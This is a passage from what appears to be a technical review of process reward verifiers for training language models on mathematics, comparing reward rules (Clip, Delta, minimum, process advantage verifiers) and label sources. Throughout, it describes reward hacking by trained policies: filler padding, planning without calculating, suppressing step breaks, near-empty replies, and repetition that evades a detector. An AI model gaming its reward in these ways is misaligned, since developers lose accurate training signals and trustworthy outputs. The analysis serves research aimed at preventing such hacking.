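| Success reward and normalised process scores, after epoch 2 | 29.66 |
| Success reward and normalised process scores, after epoch 5 | 12.36 |
| Success reward and process scores with Clip | 30.30 |
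| Success reward and process scores with Delta | 30.68 |
| Success reward and process scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

After one epoch (one pass through the training problems) with raw scores, the model was much worse than it had been before training. The other trained models had five epochs. Normalising the scores delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

### Clip and Delta

The last three rows use two corrections that Gao and colleagues devised. Let $r_h$ be the verifier's score for step $h$. Clip chooses a threshold $\eta$ and replaces the score with

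$$r^{\text{clip}}_h = \min(r_h - \eta,\ 0)$$

A step that scores above the threshold gets a reward of zero, and a step that scores below it gets a penalty. Since no step can earn a positive reward, adding steps cannot raise the total.

Delta replaces each score with its difference from the next one:

$$r^{\text{delta}}_h = \begin{cases} r_h - r_{h+1} & \text{if } h < H-1 \\ r_h & \text{if } h = H-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } h = H \end{cases}$$

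The last step gets no reward from the verifier because the success reward already covers it. These differences also telescope, so for an answer with at least two steps they add up to $r_1$, the score of the first step.

A progress reward is positive when a step scores higher than the one before it, whereas Delta's reward for a step is positive when the next step scores lower. Delta subtracts the next step's score because training credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Delta's rewards from step $h$ onwards add up to $r_h$, because the scores of later steps cancel, so each step before the last is credited with its own score plus the success reward. Progress differences from step $h$ onwards add up to $r_H - r_{h-1}$, so the credit for every step depends on the verifier's score for the finished answer.

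Delta therefore stops a step from earning credit for the filler that follows it, but the filler still earns credit for itself. An empty step with a score of 0.9 gets more credit than a hard, necessary step with a score of 0.7. The bounded total is a little misleading here, because Delta subtracts the filler's score from the reward of the step before it. Training ignores earlier rewards when it credits a step, so only the success reward discourages the filler.

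Gao and colleagues also tested the rules by padding a correct solution to a problem about sharing baseball cards. They added nonsense steps such as "Step done", repeated a middle step, or repeated the final sentence. Raw scores strongly favoured the first two kinds of padding. Fixed length penalties still favoured padding in all three tests, and dividing the total by the number of steps eventually rewarded repeating the final sentence. Clip and Delta kept the returns from nonsense steps and repeated middle steps bounded, and under Clip those returns fell as the padding grew.

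The corrections did much less to improve accuracy. With both corrections, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 points higher on MATH than it did when trained on the success reward alone. Across six models, the difference ranged from −0.42 to +0.86 points. When the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely token, all six improved, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Gao and colleagues report one figure for each set-up, with no repeat runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. The evidence that corrected scores help is much weaker than the evidence that adding up raw scores does harm.

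### Taking the minimum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute reward hacking to the summing of step rewards. Their method, PURE, instead scores an answer by its lowest-scoring step. They took the idea from how developers use process verifiers to choose among finished solutions, often scoring each solution by its lowest step score.

If step $w$ has the lowest score in the answer, PURE gives step $h$ the return

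$$G_h = \begin{cases} \min(r_h, \dots, r_H) & \text{if } h \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } h > w \end{cases}$$

The steps up to and including the worst one share its score, since they led to it, and the steps after it get nothing. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues keep the ordinary sum but first transform the scores:

$$r^{*}_h = \frac{\exp(-r_h/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{H}\exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_h$$

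The fraction gives each step a weight. The weights add up to one, and the lowest scores get most of the weight. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the weight on the lowest-scoring step approaches one, so the sum of the transformed scores approaches the minimum score. Cheng and colleagues used $T = 0.1$.

They illustrate the difference with an attempt to rotate a complex number. The first three steps describe what to do, and the next six carry it out, with mistakes. The verifier gives the wrong steps negative scores. If the step rewards are summed, training makes the planning steps more likely and the faulty calculation steps less likely, so a model can learn to plan without ever calculating. If the minimum is used instead, every step becomes less likely, with the largest drop at the first wrong step.

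### A padded answer under each rule

Suppose a verifier scores the three steps of a solution 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The model then adds ten filler steps, and the verifier mistakenly scores each of them 0.9. For the progress differences, suppose the verifier also scores the problem before any steps at 0.5. The table shows the total process rewards, excluding any reward for a correct answer. The last column is for an answer that contains only the filler.

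| Rule | Solution | Solution and filler | Filler only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 2.4 | 11.4 | 9.0 |
| Clip, threshold 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Progress differences | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Progress differences, end potential set to zero | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

*All scores are invented for illustration.*

With a raw sum, each filler step adds 0.9 to the total, which can grow without limit. Clip gives the filler zero because 0.9 is above the threshold. Delta's total stays at the first step's score, and the minimum stays at the worst step's score of 0.7, which appended text cannot raise.

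Progress differences reward only the first filler step here, which raises the score from 0.7 to 0.9 and earns 0.2. The other nine earn nothing. Since no score can exceed 1, padding this solution can never gain more than 0.3 in total. If the verifier had scored the filler correctly, the score would have stayed at 0.7 and the gain would have been zero. So progress differences limit what a model can gain from padding, but they don't remove the gain when the verifier makes a mistake. Setting the end potential to zero does remove it, but also makes the total the same for every answer.

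In the last column, however, filler with no solution scores at least as well as the solution under all six rules. Taking the minimum makes padding a solution pointless, but a model can still raise its reward by leaving out the difficult step. Training therefore needs another incentive to solve the problem, usually a reward for the correct final answer.

PURE's transform also only approximates a minimum. At a temperature of 0.1, the three solution steps have a transformed total of 0.74, and adding the ten filler steps raises it to 0.82 because together they take weight away from the worst step. This increase shrinks as the gap between good and bad scores widens, and PURE's verifier widens that gap by giving wrong steps negative scores.

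Under the minimum, a false step also sets the score for the whole answer even if the model notices the problem and recovers. With progress differences, the recovery adds back the reward that the mistake subtracted.

### What the minimum achieved in training

Cheng and colleagues trained a process verifier on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, then used it to train three base models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. One version used only the verifier's scores, another used only checked final answers, and a third used the verifier's scores on every problem and checked answers on a tenth of them. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

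| Base model | Before training | Checked answers only | Verifier only (minimum) | Verifier (minimum) and 10% checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, even when a tenth of the problems had checked answers. By step 80 the average score was around 30, compared with 39.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. On one benchmark, models that used the verifier reached the same accuracy as the version with checked answers alone in about 30% as many steps.

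The best average score, 53.3, depends heavily on a single benchmark. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the combined method scored 82.5%, while the version with only checked answers scored 60%. That nine-problem difference accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points between their overall averages. On the other four benchmarks, the combined method averaged 46.0 and the other version 45.3. The combined method also scored higher on the other two base models, so it probably does help, but by less than the 5-point gap suggests.

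All these scores come from the best saved checkpoint of each run, so they don't show what happened later. When the verifier was the only source of reward, every run ended in reward hacking. In the run that Cheng and colleagues describe in most detail, the share of correct answers fell sharply at step 270 while the verifier's scores rose. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used PURE's training method to compare a verifier that needed no human step labels with a supervised one. On Qwen2.5-7B, the policy hacked both verifiers before training finished, in different ways. Using the minimum seems to delay hacking rather than prevent it. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems kept training about as stable as using checked answers alone.

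Cheng and colleagues sort the hacking they saw into three kinds:

- **Planning without solving.** This is the habit that the sum encourages. Asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, a model wrote seven steps about which identities to use and never put in any numbers.
- **Writing everything as one step.** The training code split answers into steps at blank lines. In one version, it also subtracted an average step reward from every step, so that an answer with more steps lost more. The model learned to stop writing blank lines. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by changing the baseline.
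- **Writing almost nothing.** With only the verifier's scores as reward, long training ended in empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you."

Every rule for combining step rewards assumes that the steps are fixed. The blank-line trick breaks this assumption because when formatting decides where a step ends, the policy controls how many rewards are added up.

Checking final answers did not prevent every failure either. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with both kinds of reward and doubled the weight of the verifier's scores. Until step 360, long and repetitive answers were usually wrong, and training remained stable. At step 361, some highly repetitive answers began to pass the outcome check and earn the full reward. By step 365, accuracy had collapsed. The verifier did not penalize the repetition because its training data contained nothing like these answers.

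Cheng and colleagues then tried giving such answers a reward of zero, using a detector that looked for repeated stretches of text. This did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the detector could not recognise.

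## Process advantage verifiers, which measure progress with a second model

Setlur and colleagues credit each step with its own progress and don't add the progress of later steps, which avoids the question of how to add up step rewards. They measure progress with a second model, the prover, and train a process advantage verifier (PAV) to predict it. Their aim was faster learning, so most of what the method implies for reward hacking comes from the mathematics and from side results of the experiments.

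### The effective reward

Ordinary training maximises $J(\pi)$, the policy's average outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues add the progress of every step under the prover $\mu$, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\ell(\pi) = J(\pi) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{a}\pi(a \mid s_h)\,A^{\mu}(s_h,a)\right]$$

Here $\pi'$ is the policy from the previous update, and the expectation is over the prefixes $s_h$ that it reaches before each step. The new policy chooses the steps, but the old one supplies the prefixes. The gradient of the second term therefore reflects how much progress a step makes at once, and leaves out how the step changes the prefixes that come later. The full gradient is

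$$\nabla \ell(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\,\bigl(Q^{\pi}(s_h,a_h) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\bigr)\right]$$

Setlur and colleagues call the inner bracket the effective reward.

Suppose a policy fails every attempt at a hard problem. The outcome reward is always zero, so the policy learns nothing from the problem under outcome-only training. But one of the failed attempts may contain a step that raises the prover's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5. With $\alpha = 5$, that step receives a reward of 1.5 and becomes more likely, even though the final answer was wrong. A step that lowers the prover's chance from 0.5 to 0.2 receives −1.5. Setlur and colleagues attribute most of the method's benefit to this kind of exploration, in which the policy keeps useful steps from failed attempts.

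In practice the learned verifier predicts the prover's chance of success, and progress is the difference between two consecutive predictions.

### Why later progress has to stay out

It might seem natural to credit a step with all the progress that follows it, as training usually does with rewards. The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, shows what would happen:

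$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)\right] = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

The policy's total progress, averaged over its answers, equals its own success rate minus the prover's. For language models, this follows because the progress of the steps in an answer forms a telescoping sum.

If training credited steps with later progress too, the objective would become

$$J(\pi) + \alpha\bigl(J(\pi) - J(\mu)\bigr) = (1+\alpha)\,J(\pi) - \alpha J(\mu)$$

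The prover's success rate does not depend on the policy, so the gradient would be the outcome gradient multiplied by $1+\alpha$. On average, the prover would contribute nothing, whichever model the developer chose.

Suppose the first step of a two-step answer raises the prover's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6, and the second contains a fatal mistake that lowers it to zero. With summed credit, the first step gets 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, the same as it would get from an outcome reward with a baseline of 0.3. PAV's progress term provides more information because it leaves later changes out of each step's credit, so the first step gets +0.3 and the second gets −0.6.

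### Why the policy cannot be its own prover

With the policy as prover, the effective reward becomes

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\pi}(s,a) = (1+\alpha)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \alpha V^{\pi}(s)$$

The last term is the same for every step from a given prefix, so it acts as a baseline and has no effect on the average update. The remaining terms equal the outcome reward multiplied by $1+\alpha$. A policy that rarely succeeds is also a poor prover for itself, because its chance of success stays near zero after almost any step, good or bad.

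The equivalence holds for averages over unlimited samples, but real training uses few. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) study the case in which the policy is its own prover in *VinePPO*. PPO, a common training algorithm, uses a second neural network to predict how well the policy will do from each prefix. VinePPO replaces those predictions by restarting the policy from prefixes inside an answer and averaging the outcomes. *VinePPO* reports higher accuracy than PPO on MATH and GSM8K, in as little as a third of the wall-clock time. More accurate credit for each step can thus speed up training without a second model.

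Another advantage of VinePPO is that the policy has no learned verifier to exploit, because the step credits come from fresh completions graded by the outcome check. The policy can still exploit the outcome check.

### Why a middling prover gives the clearest signal

One easy way to build a stronger prover is to give the policy several tries. A best-of-$K$ prover samples $K$ completions from a prefix and succeeds if at least one is correct (assuming that it can recognise the correct one). If the policy succeeds from the prefix with probability $q$, the prover succeeds with probability

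$$Q^{\mu} = 1 - (1-q)^K$$

The table applies this formula to two steps. Both raise the policy's own chance of success by 0.10, but the first starts from a low chance and the second from a fairly high one.

| $K$ | Prover's chance before and after, when $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | Progress | Progress when $q$ rises from 0.6 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 to 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
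| 4 | 0.34 to 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.57 to 0.83 | 0.26 | less than 0.01 |
| 32 | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.03 | less than 0.01 |

For the first step, giving the prover four or eight tries multiplies the signal by about 2.5. With 32 tries, the prover nearly always succeeds whether or not the policy took the step, so the signal almost disappears. For the second step, every extra try weakens the signal. The best prover therefore depends on how good the policy is, and a prover that suits the start of training may be too strong later.

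A filler step leaves $q$ unchanged, so the formula gives the same result before and after it, and the step earns zero at every value of $K$. This argument for progress rewards does not depend on finding the right prover, as long as the estimates are accurate.

A larger model is another kind of strong prover, and it can fail for an additional reason. Setlur and colleagues tried to improve a 9-billion-parameter prover by discounting its successes according to how many more steps it needed, so that a useful step would earn credit for shortening the remaining work. The discounted 9B prover still trained a 2-billion-parameter policy less well than a plain 2B prover did. Their explanation is that a strong prover tends to ignore what the policy has written and start its own solution, so it needs about the same number of steps from any prefix.

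### What the theory says about a good prover

Setlur and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 sets out two requirements for a good prover. It concerns one idealised update with a small learning rate $\gamma$ and $\alpha = 1$, starting from the policy $\pi_t$. With $\rho$ as a distribution over prefixes and $C$ as a positive constant, the theorem reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\bigl[V^{\pi_{t+1}}(s) - V^{\pi_t}(s)\bigr] \;\ge\; C\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_t}\bigl[A^{\mu}(s,a)\bigr] + C\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_t}\bigl[A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi_t}(s,a)\bigr]$$

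The left side is the improvement in the policy's chance of success. The first term on the right is large when the prover's progress varies widely across the steps the policy might take. The second is positive when the same steps tend to help both the policy and the prover, and negative when steps that help one tend to hurt the other. A prover can meet both requirements even if it is weaker than the policy, which is why Setlur and colleagues distinguish their method from imitating a stronger teacher.

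The printed theorem gives the first term too much weight, though. At one point, its proof needs the prover's average progress under the old policy minus the average under the new one, and it has the subtraction the wrong way round. (The last two lines of the proof also turn the plus sign between the two terms into a minus.)

The bound cannot hold with a fixed $C$. For example, a policy might succeed about once in a million attempts from almost every prefix. A small update changes the probability of each step only slightly, so the success rate must stay close to one in a million. But the prover's progress can still vary widely between the policy's steps, in which case the theorem would imply a sizeable improvement.

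For a small learning rate, a direct calculation gives the contribution of each prefix to the improvement as approximately

$$\gamma\,\Bigl(\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_t}\bigl[A^{\pi_t}(s,a)\bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_t}\bigl[A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi_t}(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The first term is what outcome-only training would achieve, and the second is what the prover adds. The prover's immediate contribution therefore depends entirely on its agreement with the policy. Even if the prover distinguishes sharply between steps, this helps only if the distinctions correspond to differences in the policy's own chance of success.

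The case for middling provers still holds after this correction. A best-of-$K$ prover built from the current policy always ranks two steps from the same prefix in the same order as the policy's own chance of success, so the agreement term cannot be negative. If the policy is equally likely to take a step that leads to $q = 0.1$ or one that leads to $q = 0.2$, the agreement term is proportional to the progress column in the table above. Compared with its value for one try, the term is about 2.5 times as large for four tries and only a third as large for 32.

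The calculation covers a single update, so it misses later benefits. If a policy has no chance of solving the problem from either of two prefixes, favouring the one from which the prover succeeds more often brings no immediate gain. Doing so can still move the policy towards prefixes from which it later learns to solve the problem. Setlur and colleagues make this argument for exploration, and their experiments support it more than the theorem does.

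### What happens to the shaping guarantee

Setlur and colleagues say in an appendix that PAV inherits the guarantee of potential-based shaping. But that guarantee assumes that training maximises an answer's total reward, so it does not automatically cover PAV's one-step credit.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie analyse the version that uses totals. They use the performance difference lemma to prove that replacing the original reward with progress under any prover leaves the best policy unchanged. They also use a two-step example to prove that replacing it with the prover's chance of success can change the best policy.

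In the example, the first step leads to route B or route C. The best second step earns 1 on route B and 2/3 on route C. The prover chooses its second step poorly and earns 0 on B and 1/2 on C. It takes route B, so its expected reward at the start is 0. The table compares the routes for a policy that always takes the best second step, and its last column applies PAV's formula.

| Route | True reward | Total if each step earns the prover's expected reward after it | Total progress | PAV's effective reward for the first step, $\alpha = 5$ |
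|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 2/3 + 5/2 ≈ 3.2 |

Total progress ranks the routes correctly. Rewarding the prover's expected reward favours C and lowers the policy's reward by 1/3. PAV's one-step credit also favours C, as it does for any $\alpha$ above 2/3, because the prover cannot finish route B and the step towards B therefore earns no progress. In mathematics, B might be an elegant method that the prover always gets wrong, and PAV could then steer the policy towards clumsier methods that the prover can complete.

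This is a made-up worst case, and it requires the policy and prover to rank steps differently. The problem cannot arise with an exact best-of-$K$ prover that developers rebuild from the current policy at every update, because the two always rank steps the same way. A frozen prover does not prevent the problem, because the policy may learn to finish routes that the prover cannot. The values of $\alpha$ that worked best in the Gemma training runs, 3 and 5, are also well above the threshold in this example.

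*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* also gives a bound for imperfect verifiers. If training maximises the total predicted progress, the policy falls short of the best possible reward by at most

$$2H\sqrt{C_{\nu}}\;\varepsilon + \varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$$

$H$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ is the verifier's root-mean-square error on its data, and $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ is the shortfall from imperfect optimisation. The coverage term $C_{\nu}$ is the largest factor by which any policy could visit a pair of prefix and step more often than that pair appears in the verifier's data.

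With ten steps, a coverage factor of 100 and a typical error of 0.01, the first term is 2, while the reward only ranges from 0 to 1. The coverage factor for a language model could be far larger than 100, because a prefix contains the whole answer so far and few long prefixes recur. The theorem therefore gives little protection against a policy that hacks a learned verifier by writing unusual text on which the verifier is wrong.

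### A test with exact progress

Setlur and colleagues first tried the effective reward on an artificial problem with no learned verifier. A small network writes sequences of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 15 and earns a reward of 1 only if a hidden subsequence appears in the output. The prover is a simple program that gives extra weight to the correct next token when the latest tokens match the start of the hidden subsequence. A strength setting controls how much weight it adds. The researchers computed the policy's chance of success and the prover's progress exactly, and set $\alpha$ to 1.

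The policy started as an imitation of a program with strength 5. With a prover of strength 10, it reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 1,000 training iterations, while outcome-only training needed more than 10,000. After 100 iterations, when neither policy was fully trained, the chance of finding the subsequence in $N$ attempts grew five times faster with $N$ under the effective reward than under outcome-only training.

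Only provers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped. Weaker provers could not finish even when the policy had part of the subsequence right, and stronger ones finished about equally often from any prefix, so in both cases progress was close to zero at most steps.

The test supports the explanation of why a middling prover speeds up learning. It cannot show whether PAV resists hacking, because the progress estimates were exact and the task had no shortcuts to exploit.

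### Training Gemma on mathematics

The main experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned each model on solutions to MATH, a collection of competition problems, and then on correct solutions that the model had written itself. They then applied reinforcement learning with either the effective reward or outcome rewards alone, and compared the results on 500 held-out MATH problems.

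| | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Training iterations | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Weight on progress, $\alpha$ | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Accuracy after training with PAV (mean of three runs) | 25.8% | 55.7% |
| Gain since the start of reinforcement learning | 11 points | 15 points |
| Lead over outcome-only training | 7 points | 6–7 points |
| Speed in reaching the accuracy of outcome-only training | 6 times faster | 5 times faster |

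This report gives the 9B model's lead as a range because the figure is more than 7 points for both models in the paper's main text, but 6 points for this one in the appendix. Repeat runs with PAV differed by less than 0.3 points, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the gain. The test set adds more uncertainty, since with 500 problems each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two points.

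The paper is also not entirely clear about what reward the outcome-only runs used. The objective rewards final answers that match stored ones, but the compute estimate describes a learned outcome reward model scoring the solutions. If the baseline used a learned model, some of PAV's lead could come from errors in that model.

The speed figures are measured in training iterations, and each iteration takes more computation with PAV. Answers had about ten steps, and the code ran the verifier separately on each prefix, so scoring took about ten times as much computation. Even so, Setlur and colleagues estimate that the 2B model needed $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations with PAV to reach an accuracy that took $5.9 \times 10^{18}$ with outcome rewards. The verifier also needs about ten times as much training data as an outcome reward model, though developers can spread that effort over repeated use.

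Setlur and colleagues chose the weight on progress using a separate validation set. The weight did not need precise tuning, since most values between 0.5 and 6 gave some improvement over outcome rewards alone.

#### More varied answers

Setlur and colleagues also measured Pass@$N$, the chance that at least one of $N$ sampled answers is correct. For the 2B model, PAV training beat outcome-only training by more than 7 points at every $N$ up to 128. With 64 or more samples, the outcome-only model did worse than the fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning had started from. Setlur and colleagues suggest that outcome-only training had narrowed the range of answers the model would try.

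The fine-tuned model had failed to solve some problems in 256 attempts. With only 16 or 32 attempts, the PAV-trained model solved substantially more of these than the outcome-only model did. This fits the exploration argument, since credit for useful steps in failed answers should matter most on problems where nearly every answer fails.

These verifiers also improved search without further training the policy. Beam search guided by the effective reward was 8–10 points more accurate than sampling whole solutions and selecting the best with an outcome reward model. For the 2B policy, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32, which is roughly consistent with the formula. For a 27B policy, the 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model itself.

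#### A weak prover worked best

In reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues tried the fine-tuned 2B and 9B models as provers. The 2B model worked better for both policies, even though the 9B policy was stronger than the 2B prover from the start. The better prover for the 2B policy was an earlier version of itself. A policy gains no new information from being its own prover, but a frozen copy becomes a different model as soon as the policy changes.

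A weak prover may also make filler less attractive, though Setlur and colleagues did not test this. Their baseline predicts the average effective reward at each prefix, so training makes a step more likely if its reward is above that average. Suppose a policy solves half of its problems and takes ten steps on each one. If the prover solves 20% of them, the performance difference lemma gives the policy an average progress of (0.5 − 0.2)/10 = 0.03 per step. A filler step makes no progress, so at a typical prefix it is below average and becomes less likely. If the prover solves 80%, average progress is −0.03 and the same filler becomes more likely. With $\alpha = 5$, the filler's effective reward differs from the average by 0.15 in each case.

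This calculation assumes that the progress estimates are accurate and that filler doesn't change the policy's own chance of success. It also describes a typical prefix, and individual prefixes will differ. But it gives developers a reason other than speed to avoid provers that are much stronger than the policy.

### What the training runs show about reward hacking

Setlur and colleagues trained the 2B model with an outcome reward plus the starting policy's chance of success at each step, the quantity that most earlier automated verifiers predicted. Test accuracy fell quickly while the training reward kept rising, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. With PAV, accuracy kept improving over the same 10,000 iterations. This comparison and the rephrasing habit they saw when they rewarded a strong prover's chance of success are the best evidence from their work that progress is safer to reward.

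However, the comparison changes more than one thing. Unlike the chance of success, progress subtracts a baseline, so a better baseline might have prevented some of the collapse. The paper also plots only test accuracy for the PAV run, which would not show whether PAV's predictions had drifted away from the prover's real progress without yet hurting accuracy.

The verifier stayed frozen throughout, even though the policy overtook both provers within a few updates. It still kept helping, which is encouraging because a changing policy produces prefixes increasingly unlike the verifier's training data. Setlur and colleagues could not run experiments that updated the prover during training, but they expect this would increase the gains. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) is more pessimistic and argues that a sufficiently capable policy will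 eventually break any frozen verifier.

Several features of the set-up limited how much hacking could occur. Answers could be at most 512 tokens long, which left little room for padding. A penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from its starting point, and the learning rate was low. The policies were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and Setlur and colleagues used the 27B model only for search. Every problem was a mathematics question with a checkable answer, so the policy had no test suites to tamper with or hidden answers to find. PAV remained useful for thousands of updates under these conditions, but the runs did not test longer training or a more capable policy.

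A more direct test would track the verifier's score and the true reward side by side. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) does this for a different kind of verifier. The task is to explain the decisions of executable rules, such as those controlling access to a computer system, and software can check both the decision and the reasons given. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models against deliberately flawed verifiers while an exact verifier scored every answer. In every repeat run, models trained with one over-generous verifier ended up with a lower true reward than models trained on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. A second over-generous verifier, built differently, led to even more hacking.

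Developers could check PAV in a similar way. At intervals during training, they could sample completions from the prover at the policy's current prefixes, grade them, and compare the results with the verifier's predictions. If the policy were learning to exploit the verifier, the predictions should increasingly exceed the graded results. Setlur and colleagues suggest replacing the learned verifier with such completions, which would remove its prediction errors but would require sampling many completions for every answer in training.

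## How process verifiers are trained without human labels

Completing every answer many times during training takes a lot of computation, so developers usually do the sampling in advance and train a verifier to predict the results. The sampling replaces human labelling but introduces its own errors. Newer methods take their labels from other models, from proof checkers or from final outcomes alone.

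### Labels from sampled completions

Math-Shepherd, which Peiyi Wang and colleagues published in 2024, made the sampling method popular. A model writes several answers to each problem, and a program cuts each answer into steps. A model then finishes the solution $n$ times from the end of each step, and the outcome check marks each completion. If $k$ of the completions pass, the prefix up to that step gets the soft label $k/n$. The common rule instead gives a hard label of 1 if at least one completion passes and 0 if none do.

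With eight completions per step, a ten-step answer needs 80 completions. OmegaPRM, a method that Liangchen Luo and colleagues published the same year, reduces this number by searching for the first error. It starts by sampling completions from the middle of a failed answer. If some succeed, the first error must come later, and if none do, it probably comes earlier. Each test halves the number of steps left to search, so a 16-step answer needs about four tests.

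### Random errors

If the true chance of success from a prefix is $q$, the standard error of an estimate from $n$ completions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

Progress is the difference between two such estimates. If both chances are close to 0.3, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single estimate. The last column of the table is for a useful step that raises the true chance from 0.3 to 0.4.

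| Completions per prefix | Standard error of one estimate | Standard error of the difference | How often the useful step seems to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 20% |

Even with 20 completions, the typical error is larger than the progress most steps make. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 would take about 170 completions per prefix. The errors of neighbouring steps are also correlated, because each estimate is used to score two steps. If a prefix's estimate is too high by chance, the step that ends it looks better than it is, and the next step looks worse by the same amount.

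A verifier learns from many similar prefixes, so it can average out much of this noise, and its predictions may be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Averaging does not remove errors that always go in the same direction.

### Systematic errors

A wrong step can be labelled good because the model completing the solution sometimes corrects the mistake. Suppose it does so one time in ten. The hard label counts a step as good if any completion succeeds, so it mislabels the wrong step 57% of the time with eight completions and 88% of the time with 20. But when Zhang and colleagues required a larger share of the eight completions to succeed, their verifiers got worse, probably because a stricter rule also labels correct steps on hard problems as wrong.

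A solution can also reach the right answer by luck after a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions in which a 7-billion-parameter model got the right answer, and found faulty reasoning in a larger share of them on harder problems. When they tested verifiers on flawed solutions of this kind, one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the first wrong step in 3.8% of them, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels.

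Some verifiers trained without human step labels behave much like outcome reward models. Math-Shepherd's verifier and three other public ones gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of the solutions they selected.

A mistaken step can get a good label if the model later repairs the mistake. This label is misleading only if the developer reads it as a judgement of correctness. A progress verifier measures how much a step changes the model's chance of success, so it should score a wrong step near zero if the model can easily recover from it. Random errors are a problem for both uses, and they affect progress more because progress is the difference between two estimates.

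### The data behind process advantage verifiers

Setlur and colleagues collect PAV training data by having the prover write "seed" answers and then complete each prefix of those answers. A fixed sampling budget can go towards more seed answers, which cover a wider range of prefixes, or more completions per prefix, which make each label less noisy. They compared the options by using the resulting verifiers to guide a search. Favouring seed answers worked better with a small budget, and favouring completions worked better with a larger one.

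They also chose seed answers with a "first pit" search, which OmegaPRM and other earlier work had used:

1. Find prefixes from which the model often succeeds.
2. Take a failed answer that continues from one of these prefixes.
3. Find the first step after which no completion succeeds. This is the pit.
4. Add every prefix up to the pit to the training data, with many completions for each.

An answer that goes from a good chance of success to none must contain at least one step with large negative progress. Verifiers trained on these answers guided search better than verifiers trained on randomly sampled answers, especially when there were few seed answers.

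The final data sets had more than 300,000 labelled prefixes for each policy, with 20 completions per prefix, or over six million completions per policy. Setlur and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict the labels. Because the labels were unevenly distributed, they sampled equally from prefixes with estimates below 0.5 and from those at or above it. This may bias the predictions. If most estimates are low, for example, the verifier will tend to overestimate the chance of success when it is unsure. Progress is the difference between two predictions, so part of this bias cancels out.

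For best-of-$K$ provers, the verifier was trained on single attempts and its predictions were converted with the best-of-$K$ formula. Where the formula enlarges a step's progress, it enlarges the verifier's errors by about as much, so the larger signal is no more accurate.

### Labels from a judge

ProcessBench, the usual test of how well a verifier finds errors, contains 3,400 human-labelled solutions to problems from four collections, ranging from grade-school exercises (GSM8K) to olympiad-level mathematics (Omni-MATH). For each solution, the verifier must identify the first wrong step or accept the solution. Its score on each collection is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, and these four scores are then averaged. A verifier that accepts everything therefore scores zero. The verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored only 7.7 on Omni-MATH because it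 found just 4% of the errors, although it accepted 95% of the sound solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge to assess the steps of each solution in the 860,000 examples that they had labelled with completions. A verifier trained on the judge's labels scored 46.5 overall, compared with 40.1 for the one trained on completions and 56.5 for the one trained on the smaller set of human labels. The verifier trained on completions did better than the one trained on the judge's labels on GSM8K (74.0 against 60.9) but much worse on Omni-MATH (19.8 against 36.1).

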